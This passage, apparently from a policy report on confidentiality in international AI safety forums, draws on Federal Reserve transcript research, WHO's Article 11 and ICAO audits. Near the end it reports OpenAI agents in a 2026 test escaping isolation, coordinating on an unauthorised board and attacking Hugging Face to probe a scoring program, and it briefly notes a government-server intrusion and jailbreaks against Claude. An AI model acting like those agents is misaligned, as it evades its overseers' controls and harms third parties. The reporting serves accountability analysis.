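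Few people at today's AI meetings have this protection. Members of the UN's scientific panel on AI probably count as experts on mission, but a guest at a private dialogue or a meeting of national AI institutes does not. When the UN holds a conference away from its own offices, the host country often agrees to give invited participants similar immunity, which could cover a company scientist for a few days. It would stop a prosecutor or a customer from taking her to court over what she said there, but her employer could still dismiss her.

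## Evidence on whether closed meetings make people more candid

Immunity from lawsuits and rules against naming speakers are worth having only if people say more when they feel protected. Most organisers assume they do, and the belief is old. James Madison thought secrecy was critical to the success of the American Constitutional Convention of 1787, as Meade and Stasavage note in a summary of their research on central banking. Economists have since tested whether committee members say more when their meetings are secret, with mixed results.

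### What being watched does to an expert

People with "career concerns" act partly to impress whoever will decide their future. Economists expect observation to encourage such people to prepare, because outsiders will notice poor work, but also to conform, because outsiders will notice an unusual opinion that turns out to be wrong.

In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) argues that the effect of transparency depends on whether an employer sees the consequences of an expert's advice or the advice itself. An expert whose advice is visible has a reason to ignore useful private information and say what an able expert would be expected to say. According to Prat, this can hurt the employer by making the advice less likely to be right and by making it harder to tell which experts are good.

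Being observed can also make people exaggerate. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018), a study of the committee that sets American interest rates, describes models in which experts who know their own ability take unexpected positions to look clever. A public panel on AI risks could therefore produce both timid agreement and overconfident predictions.

Stasavage (2004), in *Open-Door or Closed-Door?*, accepts that open international talks help the public hold officials to account. In his model, however, officials in open talks may take a harder line than their own public would want, to prove their loyalty, and the talks may then fail. Fingleton and Raith, in *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, similarly conclude that less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively when their employers can watch the whole process.

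Private talk can be frank and still harm people outside the conversation. In *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, a laboratory experiment by Agranov and Tergiman, participants who had to compete used private channels to seek favours from those in power. Making all communication public reduced this competition and made the outcomes more equal. Rival AI companies in a closed meeting might be just as frank with each other about their commercial interests as about safety.

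### A warning that an expert keeps to herself

Suppose a scientist from an AI institute attends a meeting where everyone thinks a certain safeguard is probably sound. Of every 100 safeguards like it, 40 have a serious flaw. She has run a quick test that flags 30 of the 40 flawed ones and 15 of the 60 sound ones. The test flagged this safeguard, so the chance that it is flawed is 30 in 45, or two in three, which the others would want to know.

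Suppose an expert thinks there is a two-thirds chance that a flaw she has noticed is real. Assume that a correct warning raises her reputation by one unit, a false alarm in public lowers it by three, and silence leaves it unchanged because nobody else has noticed a flaw. If she warns the meeting in public, she loses a third of a unit on average (2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 3), so she says nothing. In a closed meeting, a false alarm might lower her reputation by only one unit. She would then gain a third of a unit on average by speaking, so she warns the others.

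But she could also spend a week before the meeting on a better test, which flags 36 of the 40 flawed safeguards and only 6 of the 60 sound ones. Six in seven flags would then be correct, and she would gain from giving a warning even in public.

In a public meeting, she would never speak with only the quick test, so she would gain nothing. With the better test, she would gain 3/7 of a unit in the 42% of cases where it flags a flaw, or 0.18 units on average. In a closed meeting, the better test would raise her average gain from 0.15 to 0.30 units, an increase of only 0.15. If she would give up 0.16 units to avoid the extra week of work, she does it only if the meeting is public, and the group gets a better warning. If she would give up 0.20 units to avoid it, she never does it, and making the meeting public only stops her from speaking.

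Publicity is therefore more useful when experts have time to prepare, as they usually do for a yearly forecast but not for a strange test result they noticed the day before.

The example also assumes that nobody finds out what she knew. If outsiders could later discover that her test had found a real flaw, silence would be risky too. Even with the quick test, she would speak in public if being caught staying silent would leave her more than half a unit worse off.

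### The Federal Reserve's forgotten transcripts

Researchers can rarely compare private and public discussion, because people who want privacy seldom keep full records. The US Federal Reserve kept such records by accident. Since the 1970s, staff had taped the meetings of its interest-rate committee, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), to help them write the minutes. Most members thought that the staff then erased the tapes, and did not know that a typed transcript of each meeting stayed in the archive.

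In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that transcripts of its meetings existed. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to all future meetings. Greenspan had told Congress that he feared publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they believed their words were private with what they said once they expected the public to read them. The change surprised most members and was not a response to any problem with their discussions. Before 1993 the public could see how each member voted but received only a short, unattributed account of the discussion. The change was therefore similar to moving from an unattributed readout to a named transcript.

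Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, studied 72 meetings held between 1989 and 1997. At each one, Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the other members gave their views, and the committee voted. The researchers recorded whether each member voiced disagreement with the proposal. Members did so less often after 1993, even after the researchers controlled for the state of the economy and the Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts.

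Their further tests make the explanation more convincing. The committee had always published its votes, so publishing the transcripts should not have changed how members voted, and it did not. Members also became less likely to object to a proposal in discussion and then vote for it, which would now look inconsistent. Meade and Stasavage conclude that publicity made deliberation less free and may have let Greenspan's views dominate.

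*The FOMC* (Meade, 2005) found that committee members disagreed about short-term interest rates around 30% of the time in discussion, while the official rate of dissent was 7.5%. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) examined 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. Governors disagreed with the chairman's proposal 29% of the time before they knew that the public would eventually read their objections. Disagreement then fell by about ten percentage points for the average governor and four for the average regional president, so governors still objected in roughly one case in five.

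### Better preparation and fewer questions

Hansen and his co-authors studied other ways the discussions changed. They compared the four years before the change with the four years after it, following the 19 members serving at the time. They used software to count the members' words, questions and numbers, and to sort what they said into topics.

The researchers analysed the two main parts of each meeting separately. Members spend weeks preparing for the discussion of the economy, but in the discussion of interest rates they have to react to the chairman's proposal and to one another.

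| Average change per member after October 1993 | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 10% more | 30% more |
| Separate statements | No clear change | 16% fewer |
| Questions | No clear change | 29% fewer |
| Numbers mentioned | 53% more | 45% more |

Members seem to have read out longer, more technical speeches and argued less with one another. These averages could be misleading, though, because staff began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which may have removed short interjections, and because the economy was also changing.

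Hansen and colleagues therefore also compared newcomers with veterans in the same meetings. Outsiders know less about newcomers, so newcomers have more to prove and publicity should affect them more. The researchers estimated that, in the discussion of the economy, newcomers' use of numbers rose by about 48% relative to that of colleagues with 20 more years in the Federal Reserve. Newcomers also raised a wider range of subjects. Both changes suggest that they had prepared more thoroughly.

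In the discussion of interest rates, newcomers became more cautious, making 34% fewer statements and asking 52% fewer questions relative to the veterans. They also became more likely to go along with Greenspan, but by only about 3.5%, and the result was not statistically significant when the researchers used Meade and Stasavage's own measure of dissent. The evidence that newcomers took less part in the debate is therefore stronger than the evidence that they hid their disagreement.

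To judge which effect mattered more, the researchers measured each member's influence. They defined this as how much the subjects a member raised reappeared in what colleagues said later. Newcomers became more influential relative to veterans, and their influence on what Greenspan said at the next meeting rose by 2% to 12%, depending on the measure. The researchers conclude that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity, though they do not claim that interest-rate decisions improved. Influence is an imperfect measure of useful information, since colleagues may take up a subject because it is safe to discuss.

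They advise encouraging preparation without discouraging debate. They cite the Bank of England, whose equivalent committee spent one day in open-ended discussion and the next reading out prepared statements. In 2015 the Bank committed to publish transcripts of the second day but not the first.

Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that publicity made members more likely to recommend the right policy on average, though it helped in recessions and hurt in booms. They think the average improved mainly because members set aside their personal leanings to appear competent and impartial. Dissent may therefore fall because people are hiding useful doubts or because they have stopped airing their prejudices, and counting objections cannot distinguish the two. The conclusion comes from a working paper and depends on its model's assumptions, including that some members always know the true state of the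 economy.

They also found that regional presidents responded more to unemployment in their own districts once their words would become public. This is a domestic version of the problem Stasavage identified in international talks. A delegate to an AI meeting who expects people at home to read the transcript may likewise speak more for her own country and less about the shared problem.

### Committees in the laboratory

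Transcripts record what people said, but not what they knew and kept to themselves. Experimenters can avoid this problem by giving participants their private information. In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, Fehrler and Hughes (2018) set up committees whose members wanted to look competent and had private information of varying accuracy. The members discussed a question and then voted on it.

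One experiment compared committees under three levels of transparency. Outside observers saw only the committee's decision, the decision and each member's vote, or the decision, the votes and the discussion. Transparency made the committees worse at pooling what their members knew, both when they talked and when they voted. Participants still revealed more in public than the theory predicted, so the fear of looking incompetent did not silence them completely.

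The experiment is stronger evidence of conformity than the Federal Reserve studies, because the researchers chose who was watched and what each person knew. But the accuracy of a member's information depended on her assigned ability, not her effort. Publicity therefore could not lead anyone to prepare better, which was its main benefit at the Federal Reserve, so the experiment resembles a meeting about an urgent, unexpected problem more than one with weeks of notice.

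### From central bankers to AI experts

The Federal Reserve's committee is permanent, and its members share a legal mandate and meet the same colleagues every few weeks. People at an international meeting on AI may come from rival states or companies and never meet again. Closed meetings might increase their candour more than the committee's, because they have more to lose from publicity, or less, because they do not trust one another to keep quiet. The Federal Reserve studies cannot show which is more likely.

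Committee members mostly held back opinions that might make them look foolish, whereas a company scientist who holds back a failed safety test may be protecting her employer's secret or trying to avoid a fine or a lawsuit. The rise in Danish aviation reports after the 2001 law is a closer comparison for her case.

Secrecy at the Federal Reserve also hid members' words only from outsiders, and Greenspan heard every objection either way. The studies therefore cannot show how much people hold back for fear of others in the room, and that fear may matter more when rival companies or states meet.

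People may be more candid in private conversations than in a closed meeting. In the 1990s Greenspan visited the other governors one at a time in the week before a meeting to explain his views. These visits don't seem to explain the results, which became stronger when Hansen and his co-authors left the governors out. But AI experts, too, may save their frankest remarks for a private dinner, whatever rule the organisers announce for the main session.

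If the pattern among newcomers carries over, closed doors matter most to people without an established reputation, such as junior researchers.

The evidence from AI forums is mostly impressions, such as the Frontier Model Forum's own account of what its members shared. The survey and interviews by Ebner, Jamal and their co-authors are closer to systematic, but their relevant finding is about which subjects suit cooperation. None of these sources compares what participants knew with what they were willing to say.

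Organisers could make that comparison at little cost. Before a meeting, an independent researcher could ask participants to write down their most serious concerns anonymously, then check which ones came up. If the organisers chose at random which sessions had a published record and which followed the Chatham House Rule, they could see whether the Rule brought out more of the listed concerns. This method would make it fairly easy to study opinions but harder to study secrets, because a scientist who does not trust the meeting may not trust the form either, and would leave out her worst test result.

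## Ways to hold a confidential forum to account

Even if closed sessions bring out more warnings, outsiders have to trust that somebody acts on them. A company could tell a forum about a flaw, leave it unrepaired, and later claim that it had informed the authorities. Nobody outside the forum would know what the company had said or when, so the confidentiality that protects honest engineers would also protect a negligent company.

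Private access also gives companies a chance to influence their regulators. Officials who hear about a risk only from developers may adopt the developers' view of which rules are practical, and critics can't respond to arguments they haven't heard. Companies could also use the talks as cover for restricting competition, as opponents of an antitrust exemption fear.

Poorer states and civil society groups, which are seldom invited, can lose more directly. *No Time to Gamble* (2024) reports that wealthy countries hoarded COVID-19 vaccines through secret contracts that favoured the highest bidder. It was written by The Independent Panel, a group first set up to review the international response to the pandemic. Many of the same wealthy countries had helped create a scheme to supply poorer ones, but it could not deliver what it had promised. A confidential AI forum might similarly warn its members'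 banks and hospitals about an attack while those elsewhere kept using the same vulnerable model.

Officials bound by secrecy may also know of a danger and be unable to warn the people it threatens. In January 2004 an airliner belonging to the Egyptian company Flash Airlines crashed into the Red Sea and killed all 148 people on board, most of them French tourists. Switzerland had banned the airline in 2002 over safety problems but had not told the public. Investigators disagreed about the cause of the crash, so the problems that worried the Swiss may have played no part in it, but the passengers had no chance to consider the ban when deciding whether to fly.

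### Article 11 of the International Health Regulations

An override clause addresses the last of these objections by letting a body disclose confidential information in defined circumstances. The World Health Organization (WHO) has used one for years. Its *International Health Regulations (2005)*, which bind 196 states, require a state to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event on its territory that may be an international emergency. Under Article 11, WHO then sends all the states, in confidence, the information they need to protect themselves.

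Information that a state itself reports gets extra protection. WHO may use it only to verify the event, assess it and offer help. Unless the state agrees, WHO may not make the information generally available to other states until one of several conditions is met. An AI forum could adapt most of these conditions.

| WHO may share a state's report when | Possible counterpart for an AI forum |
|---|---|
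| WHO has declared an international emergency | The forum has declared a serious danger |
| WHO has confirmed that the disease is spreading between countries | The same weakness affects models from several countries |
| Control measures will probably fail, or the state can't carry them out | The developer can't repair the weakness, or has stopped trying |
| Travel or trade makes immediate international measures necessary | People in many countries already rely on the affected model |

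WHO may also tell the public what it has told the states if other information about the event is already public and people need an authoritative account. It must consult the affected state first, but the state cannot veto the release. PBS's *International panel calls for overhaul of pandemic preparedness efforts* reported that WHO cannot publish without the state's approval. That is too simple, but it is close to the truth in the first days of an outbreak, when the state is the only source and none of the conditions holds yet.

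Unofficial reports, for example from doctors or journalists, fall outside this limit. Before WHO acts on one, it must ask the state to verify it, and the state has 24 hours to give a first reply. If the state then declines WHO's help and the risk is large enough, WHO "should" share what it knows with other states. Until an amendment took effect in September 2025, the text said only that WHO "may" do so. A government that hides an outbreak therefore has less control over the information than one that reports it. This is a clever incentive to report, but it works only if WHO has its own sources.

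WHO has also limited its own discretion by promising, in a policy statement, to disclose and publish information when the conditions in Article 11 hold, after removing personal details and informing the affected countries (WHO, 2016).

### Testing the clause in Tanzania

On 10 January 2025, WHO heard from reliable sources in Tanzania that people in the north-western Kagera region might have Marburg virus disease, which is related to Ebola and often fatal. By the next day it knew of nine suspected cases, including eight deaths. It alerted other states through a restricted website on 13 January and published a notice the day after (WHO 2025).

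The Tanzanian government denied the outbreak. Saudi Gazette's *Tanzania denies suspected Marburg outbreak after WHO alert* (2025) reported the health minister's announcement that all suspected cases had tested negative. On 20 January the president confirmed one case. She acknowledged only one death, according to The Star's *Tanzania finally confirms outbreak of Marburg virus disease* (2025). The final count was two confirmed and eight probable cases, and all ten people died.

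WHO warned other governments after three days and the public after four, which was six days before the government's confirmation. It did not need the government's agreement because its first information came from other people. If that information had come in an official report, the government might have kept it out of the public notice for longer, because WHO had not confirmed any spread to another country or declared an emergency.

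The warning did less for the victims. According to *Tanzania 2025*, an account by the American public health agency CDC, eight of the ten died before the government confirmed the outbreak. These were probably the eight deaths WHO already knew about on 11 January. The warning could still help health workers and patients' families, as well as neighbouring countries, since Kagera is a transit hub for travel to Rwanda, Uganda and Burundi.

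An earlier dispute with Tanzania had shown that WHO could publicly embarrass a government but could not force it to hand over samples. In September 2019 WHO received unofficial reports of suspected Ebola cases there, including one positive test. It asked for details several times, and ten days after the first reports it announced publicly that Tanzania had not provided them. CIDRAP's *WHO pushes Tanzania on suspected Ebola cases* explains that Tanzania maintained it had no Ebola and saw no need for a second laboratory to check. PBS's *UN agency* adds that the government refused to ship patients' samples abroad.

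A body may also be reluctant to use its power to publish. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, WHO repeatedly praised China in public while its officials complained privately that China was slow to share information such as the virus's genetic sequence. The World's *Panel suggests WHO should have more power to stop pandemics* (2021) credits the Associated Press with uncovering this. WHO may have feared that criticising China would lose it the little cooperation it had. The Independent Panel concluded that the rules "constrain rather than facilitate rapid action", and in 2021 it called for WHO to have explicit authority to publish information about outbreaks with pandemic potential immediately, without governments' approval. States adopted weaker amendments in 2024, which still do not let WHO investigate inside a country without restrictions.

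An AI institute that depends on companies for access to their models would be under similar pressure. If a clause merely permitted it to publish, it would probably not use that clause against the company it depended on most. The clause would be stronger if it required publication once a condition was met, and gave the decision to someone who didn't need the company's goodwill.

Other governments' reactions also affect whether a state reports an outbreak. *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* cites research finding that over 30% of governments violated WHO's travel recommendations during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. A state that reports promptly may therefore lose tourists and exports. A developer might likewise lose customers after a warning about its model, even when rival models have the same weakness. The forum could reduce this risk by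 testing several companies' models before it names one.

*Disseminating information on acute public health events globally* (Lata, Duque and colleagues, 2024) describes how WHO normally alerts states on the restricted site before deciding whether to issue a public notice, which may omit some of the details. WHO published 3,022 such notices between 1996 and 2022. The paper, whose authors all worked for WHO, acknowledges that checking facts with national authorities can cause delays. A decision not to publish can also prompt speculation about political pressure, as *The WHO Disease Outbreak News during the Covid-19 pandemic* notes. WHO has put its criteria for notices on its website, so outsiders can at least compare its decisions with them.

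An AI forum would need one change to this model. Its public notices should state that the danger exists, which AI models are affected and what precautions users can take, but leave out how a jailbreak works.

### How ICAO's audits became public

WHO's clause allows confidential information to be disclosed in an emergency. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, went further and made disclosure to other governments routine. In the mid-1990s it began assessing how well governments supervised their airlines, but only at a government's request, and it kept the results confidential. In 1998 its member states agreed to compulsory audits of every member, which began in January 1999. The audited state received the full report, the other members received a summary, and passengers received neither.

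Much of the pressure for openness came from outside ICAO. The American aviation regulator began assessing foreign governments' oversight in 1992 and started publishing the results in 1994. After the Flash Airlines crash, the European Union passed a law requiring a public list of airlines banned from its airspace, and the first list came out in March 2006. By then, secrecy at ICAO protected badly performing states less, because their airlines could still appear on another public list.

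ICAO widened access to its reports in stages. From 2005, all members could read one another's full reports on a secure website. In March 2006 the heads of national aviation authorities met in Montreal and agreed that ICAO should publish results with each state's consent. A state could choose how much to release, from a one-page chart to the whole report. Governments could still refuse, but ICAO would publish the names of states that had not consented by 23 March 2008.

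ICAO audited about 180 states in its first round, which ended in 2004, and about as many in the second, during which the results became public. This is reasonable evidence that publication did not wreck the programme. It is weaker evidence that states stayed candid, because members had already agreed to compulsory audits, and a state can admit auditors and still tell them as little as possible.

In 2015 ICAO found a serious weakness in how Thailand certified its airlines, and that June it marked the country with a red flag on its public website. Japan and South Korea had already blocked new flights by Thai carriers, and the United States downgraded its rating of Thailand in December. The Thai government replaced its aviation regulator and checked its airlines again, and ICAO removed the flag in October 2017. Thai airlines suffered for their government's failure, some perhaps unfairly, but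 Thailand repaired its system and stayed in ICAO's.

ICAO audits governments, so publishing the results reveals few company trade secrets. Separate rules protect pilots' safety reports. AI institutes could similarly publish how well each of them protects information, answers foreign warnings and follows up the warnings it sends, while keeping companies' test results confidential. They might also agree on a publication date at the start, since nine years passed between ICAO's first compulsory audits and the 2008 deadline.

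### Publishing later, or without names

Publishing a forum's records after a delay lets participants speak more freely than immediate publication would, but they may still hold back. The prospect of publication made Federal Reserve committee members more guarded, even with a five-year delay. A delay also weakens accountability, because by the time the records appear, an official who ignored a warning may have left office and the company may have replaced the model several times.

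Different records could have different delays. Computer security has a much shorter delay for technical flaws. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for weaknesses in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details. The deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry, and it suits a jailbreak that a company can block on its own servers. If a model's weights are published, however, the developer cannot repair copies that other people have already downloaded, so the method may have to stay secret much longer.

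A forum could also publish a prompt summary without names, as the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety do in part. When states proposed changes to the International Health Regulations in 2022, WHO published an article-by-article compilation "without attribution", so readers could judge each proposed wording separately from the government that proposed it. Leaving out names works well for proposals and opinions.

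A summary of incidents is harder to anonymise when a forum has only six member companies. If it mentions that one member postponed a release after a failed test, outsiders could look for a company that released nothing that quarter. Yearly totals of the weaknesses members reported and repaired would avoid this problem, but they would not show whether one company was responsible for all the unrepaired ones, which is what a regulator or customer would most like to know. The forum could therefore announce in advance that it will name any member that misses a repair deadline twice.

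### Auditors, declared interests and whistleblowers

An outside auditor can read the confidential records and report publicly on whether the forum follows its own rules. Britain does this for state surveillance. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, inspects the secret work of the police and intelligence agencies and publishes an annual report that includes the number of serious errors. The prime minister can withhold parts of the report. An auditor of an AI forum could check whether members used shared information only for permitted purposes, whether talks strayed into prices or launch dates, and whether anyone followed up the warnings.

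The auditor could check a random sample of items instead of reading everything. If members exchanged 200 items in a year and mishandled ten, a sample of 20 would have about a 66% chance of including at least one of the ten, and a sample of 50 would have about a 95% chance. But she could only sample what members recorded, so she would miss an unrecorded agreement made over dinner. She would also need to understand the technology, and most people who understand it have worked for the companies or hope to. It would help if someone other than the companies paid her and if she were barred from joining a member firm for a few years afterwards.

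WHO learned the value of declaring interests during the influenza pandemic of 2009. It declared the emergency on the advice of a committee and, to protect the members from outside pressure, refused to name any of them except the chairman. In June 2010 the medical journal *BMJ* reported that several experts who had helped write WHO's earlier pandemic guidance had taken money from makers of influenza drugs. WHO named the committee's members that August, once the pandemic was over. A review in 2011 found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions, but criticised the secrecy, which had drawn suspicion onto the members. The 2024 amendments require more openness about who sits on these committees, and The Independent Panel notes that WHO took this approach for its mpox emergency.

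A ban on everyone with a financial interest would exclude most of the people who know how the largest AI models work. Many of them own shares in their employer, and the value of those shares can depend on whether a model launches on time. A forum could let them give evidence but keep them out of the group that drafts its conclusions. It could also publish members' interests without publishing who said what. These measures protect the conclusions from bias from known financial interests, but they can't detect that a professor hopes for a job at a company next year.

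Insiders can reveal things that auditors don't see. WHO heard about Marburg in 2025 from people inside Tanzania. Its rules protect such sources poorly, because WHO must share unofficial reports with states and may keep the source confidential only "where it is duly justified". Even a private warning can put the person who gives it at risk. In December 2019 Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned former classmates in a private chat group about a new illness. The message leaked, and the police reprimanded him for spreading rumours.

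California's frontier AI law forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report serious dangers, and requires the largest developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. It covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer with other duties who discovers a problem may have less protection. A forum could reconcile reporting with confidentiality by following the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which protects people who report to their employer or to an authority. It also protects those who go public if an authority has failed to act in time, usually three months, or if the danger is imminent.

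A forum's secrecy agreement could include the same sequence as an exception. Without it, a participant who learned that members were ignoring a danger would have to choose between staying silent and breaking the agreement. But companies will share less if any participant can decide that their failures are an emergency. Having an independent person rule quickly on complaints would limit that risk better than leaving each participant to judge alone.

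### Rules that expire

If a secrecy rule has an expiry date, members must argue for it again to keep it. The International Health Regulations set similar time limits on WHO's temporary recommendations to states. These lapse after three months unless WHO renews them, and they may not continue beyond the second World Health Assembly after WHO declares the emergency they address.

An expiry date can achieve little if it is routinely extended. WHO declared polio an emergency in May 2014 and has renewed its recommendations every few months for more than ten years, though the regular reviews may have kept attention on the disease. Legal protections can also expire for unrelated reasons, as the American cybersecurity law of 2015 did when it lapsed while Congress argued about other spending.

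A forum could let its secrecy rules expire unless members publish, with the year's totals, a reason for renewing them. Information already shared would have to keep its promised protection, or members would share little in the months before a deadline.

### The reports on the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI and two outside groups took the opposite approach after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and published their findings. The attack took place on 11–13 July 2026, during a test of the agents' hacking ability, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI, the non-profit evaluator METR and the research group Redwood published reports on 26 August.

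METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) describes an attack that other developers would want to know about. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the agents seemed to be attacking mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers.

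A closed forum could have shared this information with its members. Publishing it also reached universities, developers in China and anyone else who runs many agents at once. Because outsiders had investigated, readers did not have to rely only on the company's description of its own failure.

The conditions were unusually favourable, however. The victim had made the attack public before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, so there was little left to keep secret. Article 11 similarly lets WHO publish once other information is already public. A company would have much more to lose from inviting investigators in if the victim had not noticed the attack, and investigators who need the company's records can usually see only what it gives them.

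An inquiry into one incident also leaves others hidden. When the reports appeared, OpenAI already knew about the Medicare intrusion but had not yet told Australia. Readers could learn a great deal about Hugging Face from the reports without learning that agents had also entered a government server.

### Can outsiders check what companies share?

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to share information on dangers with each other and with governments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on 30 yes-or-no questions about whether it had kept the commitments, using public evidence. The average score was 53%.

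| Question on information sharing | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Has it joined a forum for sharing? | 16 |
| Does it share information with other companies? | 9 |
| Does the forum share information on risks? | 7 |
| Does it share non-public information with government? | 2 |

The two were OpenAI and Anthropic, which earned the point because they had signed agreements giving the US AI institute direct access to their models. Such an agreement shows that a company has a way to share information, but not what it has shared. All 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the same institute, but the researchers found no evidence that members gave the government non-public information there.

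The other 14 may still have shared information privately. The study counted only what companies had published by the end of 2024, before the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement, and the companies had not promised to publish evidence of this kind. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may keep commitments without showing it and may lack the authority to reveal what they gave a government. A low score therefore shows only that the public can't tell whether a company kept its word, because a company that shared information privately would have looked the same as one that shared nothing.

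Companies' own safety policies are not much easier to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these documents against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the best was 34%. Phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" made it hard to tell whether a company had kept a commitment, and seven of the 12 policies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The benchmark is demanding for a young industry, and a written policy may understate what a company does. But a company that combined the best practices found across the 12 policies would have scored 54%, so a large part of the gap has causes other than technical difficulty.

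Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did to fulfil it. That would help, but the company would still be describing its own conduct. A government could confirm part of the account by publishing how many reports it received from each company and when, without revealing their contents. If a company claimed to have sent 12 reports and the government had counted three, one of them would have to explain the difference.

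Cryptography could help verify what a confidential report said. When a company sends a report to the government, both could publish a hash of it, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a word. The hash would reveal nothing practical about the report as long as the company added random characters to stop people from testing guesses at the wording. When the report became public years later, anyone could recompute the hash and confirm that the company sent exactly that text on that date. This would expose a company that rewrote its warning afterwards, or an official who denied having received it. The public would still depend on auditors, whistleblowers and victims to catch a company that never wrote a report.

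## What today's international AI bodies offer

Aviation, nuclear power and public health have had decades to develop rules on who may receive confidential information and how they may use it. The main international bodies for AI are about two years old or younger, and their members have published almost no such rules. Unpublished rules may exist, since governments often keep these arrangements private, but a company scientist deciding what to tell a meeting cannot rely on rules she has not seen.

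### The evaluation network

The evaluation network is the closest thing in AI to a standing group of technical experts from different governments. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post by the UK AI Security Institute, lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

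The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 with a short mission statement. They planned to test models together and to share results from domestic tests "as appropriate". They did not define the phrase, say who would decide what was appropriate, or set out what a recipient could do with the results. An institute can therefore withhold all its results to protect a company without breaking this commitment, while one that wants to send a warning has to negotiate its own terms. Thurnherr's tiers would have filled part of this gap, but the members have not publicly adopted them.

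The network has mostly avoided the problem in its joint tests by not using confidential information. In the first, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts led a test of Llama 3.1 405B. Meta had already published the model's weights, so it did not have to trust the institutes with anything. A second exercise compared safeguards in ten languages, and a third, in 2025, tested AI agents for faults such as leaking sensitive information. The members published their findings. The tests therefore reveal little about how members would treat a confidential result.

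More sensitive work went through a smaller group. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, with the company's cooperation. Their report, published after the release, named the company and disclosed that jailbreaks had got past most of the safeguards tested, but did not explain how to repeat them. The two institutes already worked closely together, and nothing public suggests that the full group of ten has tried the same thing.

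In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and concentrated on the science of measuring AI systems. That probably made agreement easier, because evaluators can compare methods without discussing unreleased models. It also gave the network less reason to become a place where members warn one another. The members met researchers and companies in San Diego that month, and one question they could not settle was "What information should be shared, and what should not?" In its account of the meeting, the British institute attributed views to "attendees" without naming any. The network therefore seems to practise non-attribution in its public summaries, but it has published no rule requiring it.

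The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, in 2026, when its members met in Seoul alongside companies and civil society groups (AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). The document explains how outside evaluators should choose and run automated tests, in which software grades a model's answers. It does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, the kind of testing that finds jailbreaks, and it has no section on exchanging results between members.

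Each page of the guidance is marked "OFFICIAL", a level in both the British and the Australian government's system for protecting information. The mark does no harm on a public document, but a Kenyan or French recipient of a confidential one would need to know what the mark allowed them to do with it. The network has published no table that matches one member's marks with another's.

### What the Canadian institute would share

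The Canadian AI Safety Institute has since tried to answer the question left open in San Diego. Its paper *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends openness by default. Evaluators should state a test's purpose, their method, the model version and settings, the uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest. They should withhold dangerous test questions, such as those about building weapons, and insights into breaking safeguards that would help an attacker. They should also keep some ordinary questions private, because developers might train models on them and make the test useless.

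Withholding too much information can mislead the recipient. The Canadian institute gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. If evaluators repeated the test with similar questions, the score could plausibly fall between 74% and 89%, so a rival model that scores 87% may not be better. If an institute sends a foreign government only the two scores, to keep everything else confidential, the government may draw the wrong conclusion about one of the companies. The range reveals no secrets, so institutes should always include it with the score.

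The post distinguishes the public from trusted actors, such as governments and evaluation networks, and from developers, who may need the full details of a flaw. Evaluators could send a jailbreak method securely to the model's developer or to government institutions such as the network's members. Before sharing anything from their tests, they should work out what a reader could infer from it. The advice is sound, and members can cite it as a reason to send one another jailbreaks.

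But the post is one member's advice to senders, and secure transmission protects the method only until it arrives. The post does not cover whether the receiving institute may brief its intelligence service, how long it must keep the method secret, or what happens if it fails to.

Two parts of the advice also conflict. If an evaluator discloses its relationship with a developer in each report, as the post recommends, readers may be able to work out whose model had the flaw. An institute could avoid this by leaving the relationship out of individual warnings and publishing a yearly list of all the companies that give it access. Readers would still learn about the conflict of interest, but not which warning it affected.

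Sharing information across the network is also difficult because some members have ties to regulators. The European Union takes part through its AI Office, which also enforces the AI Act, so an institute that names a company to all ten members has named it to a regulator with the power to fine. The American institute belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs export controls. Until members agree on limits to how shared information may be used, an institute would be wise to choose recipients one at a time.

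### The US-China channel and dialogue

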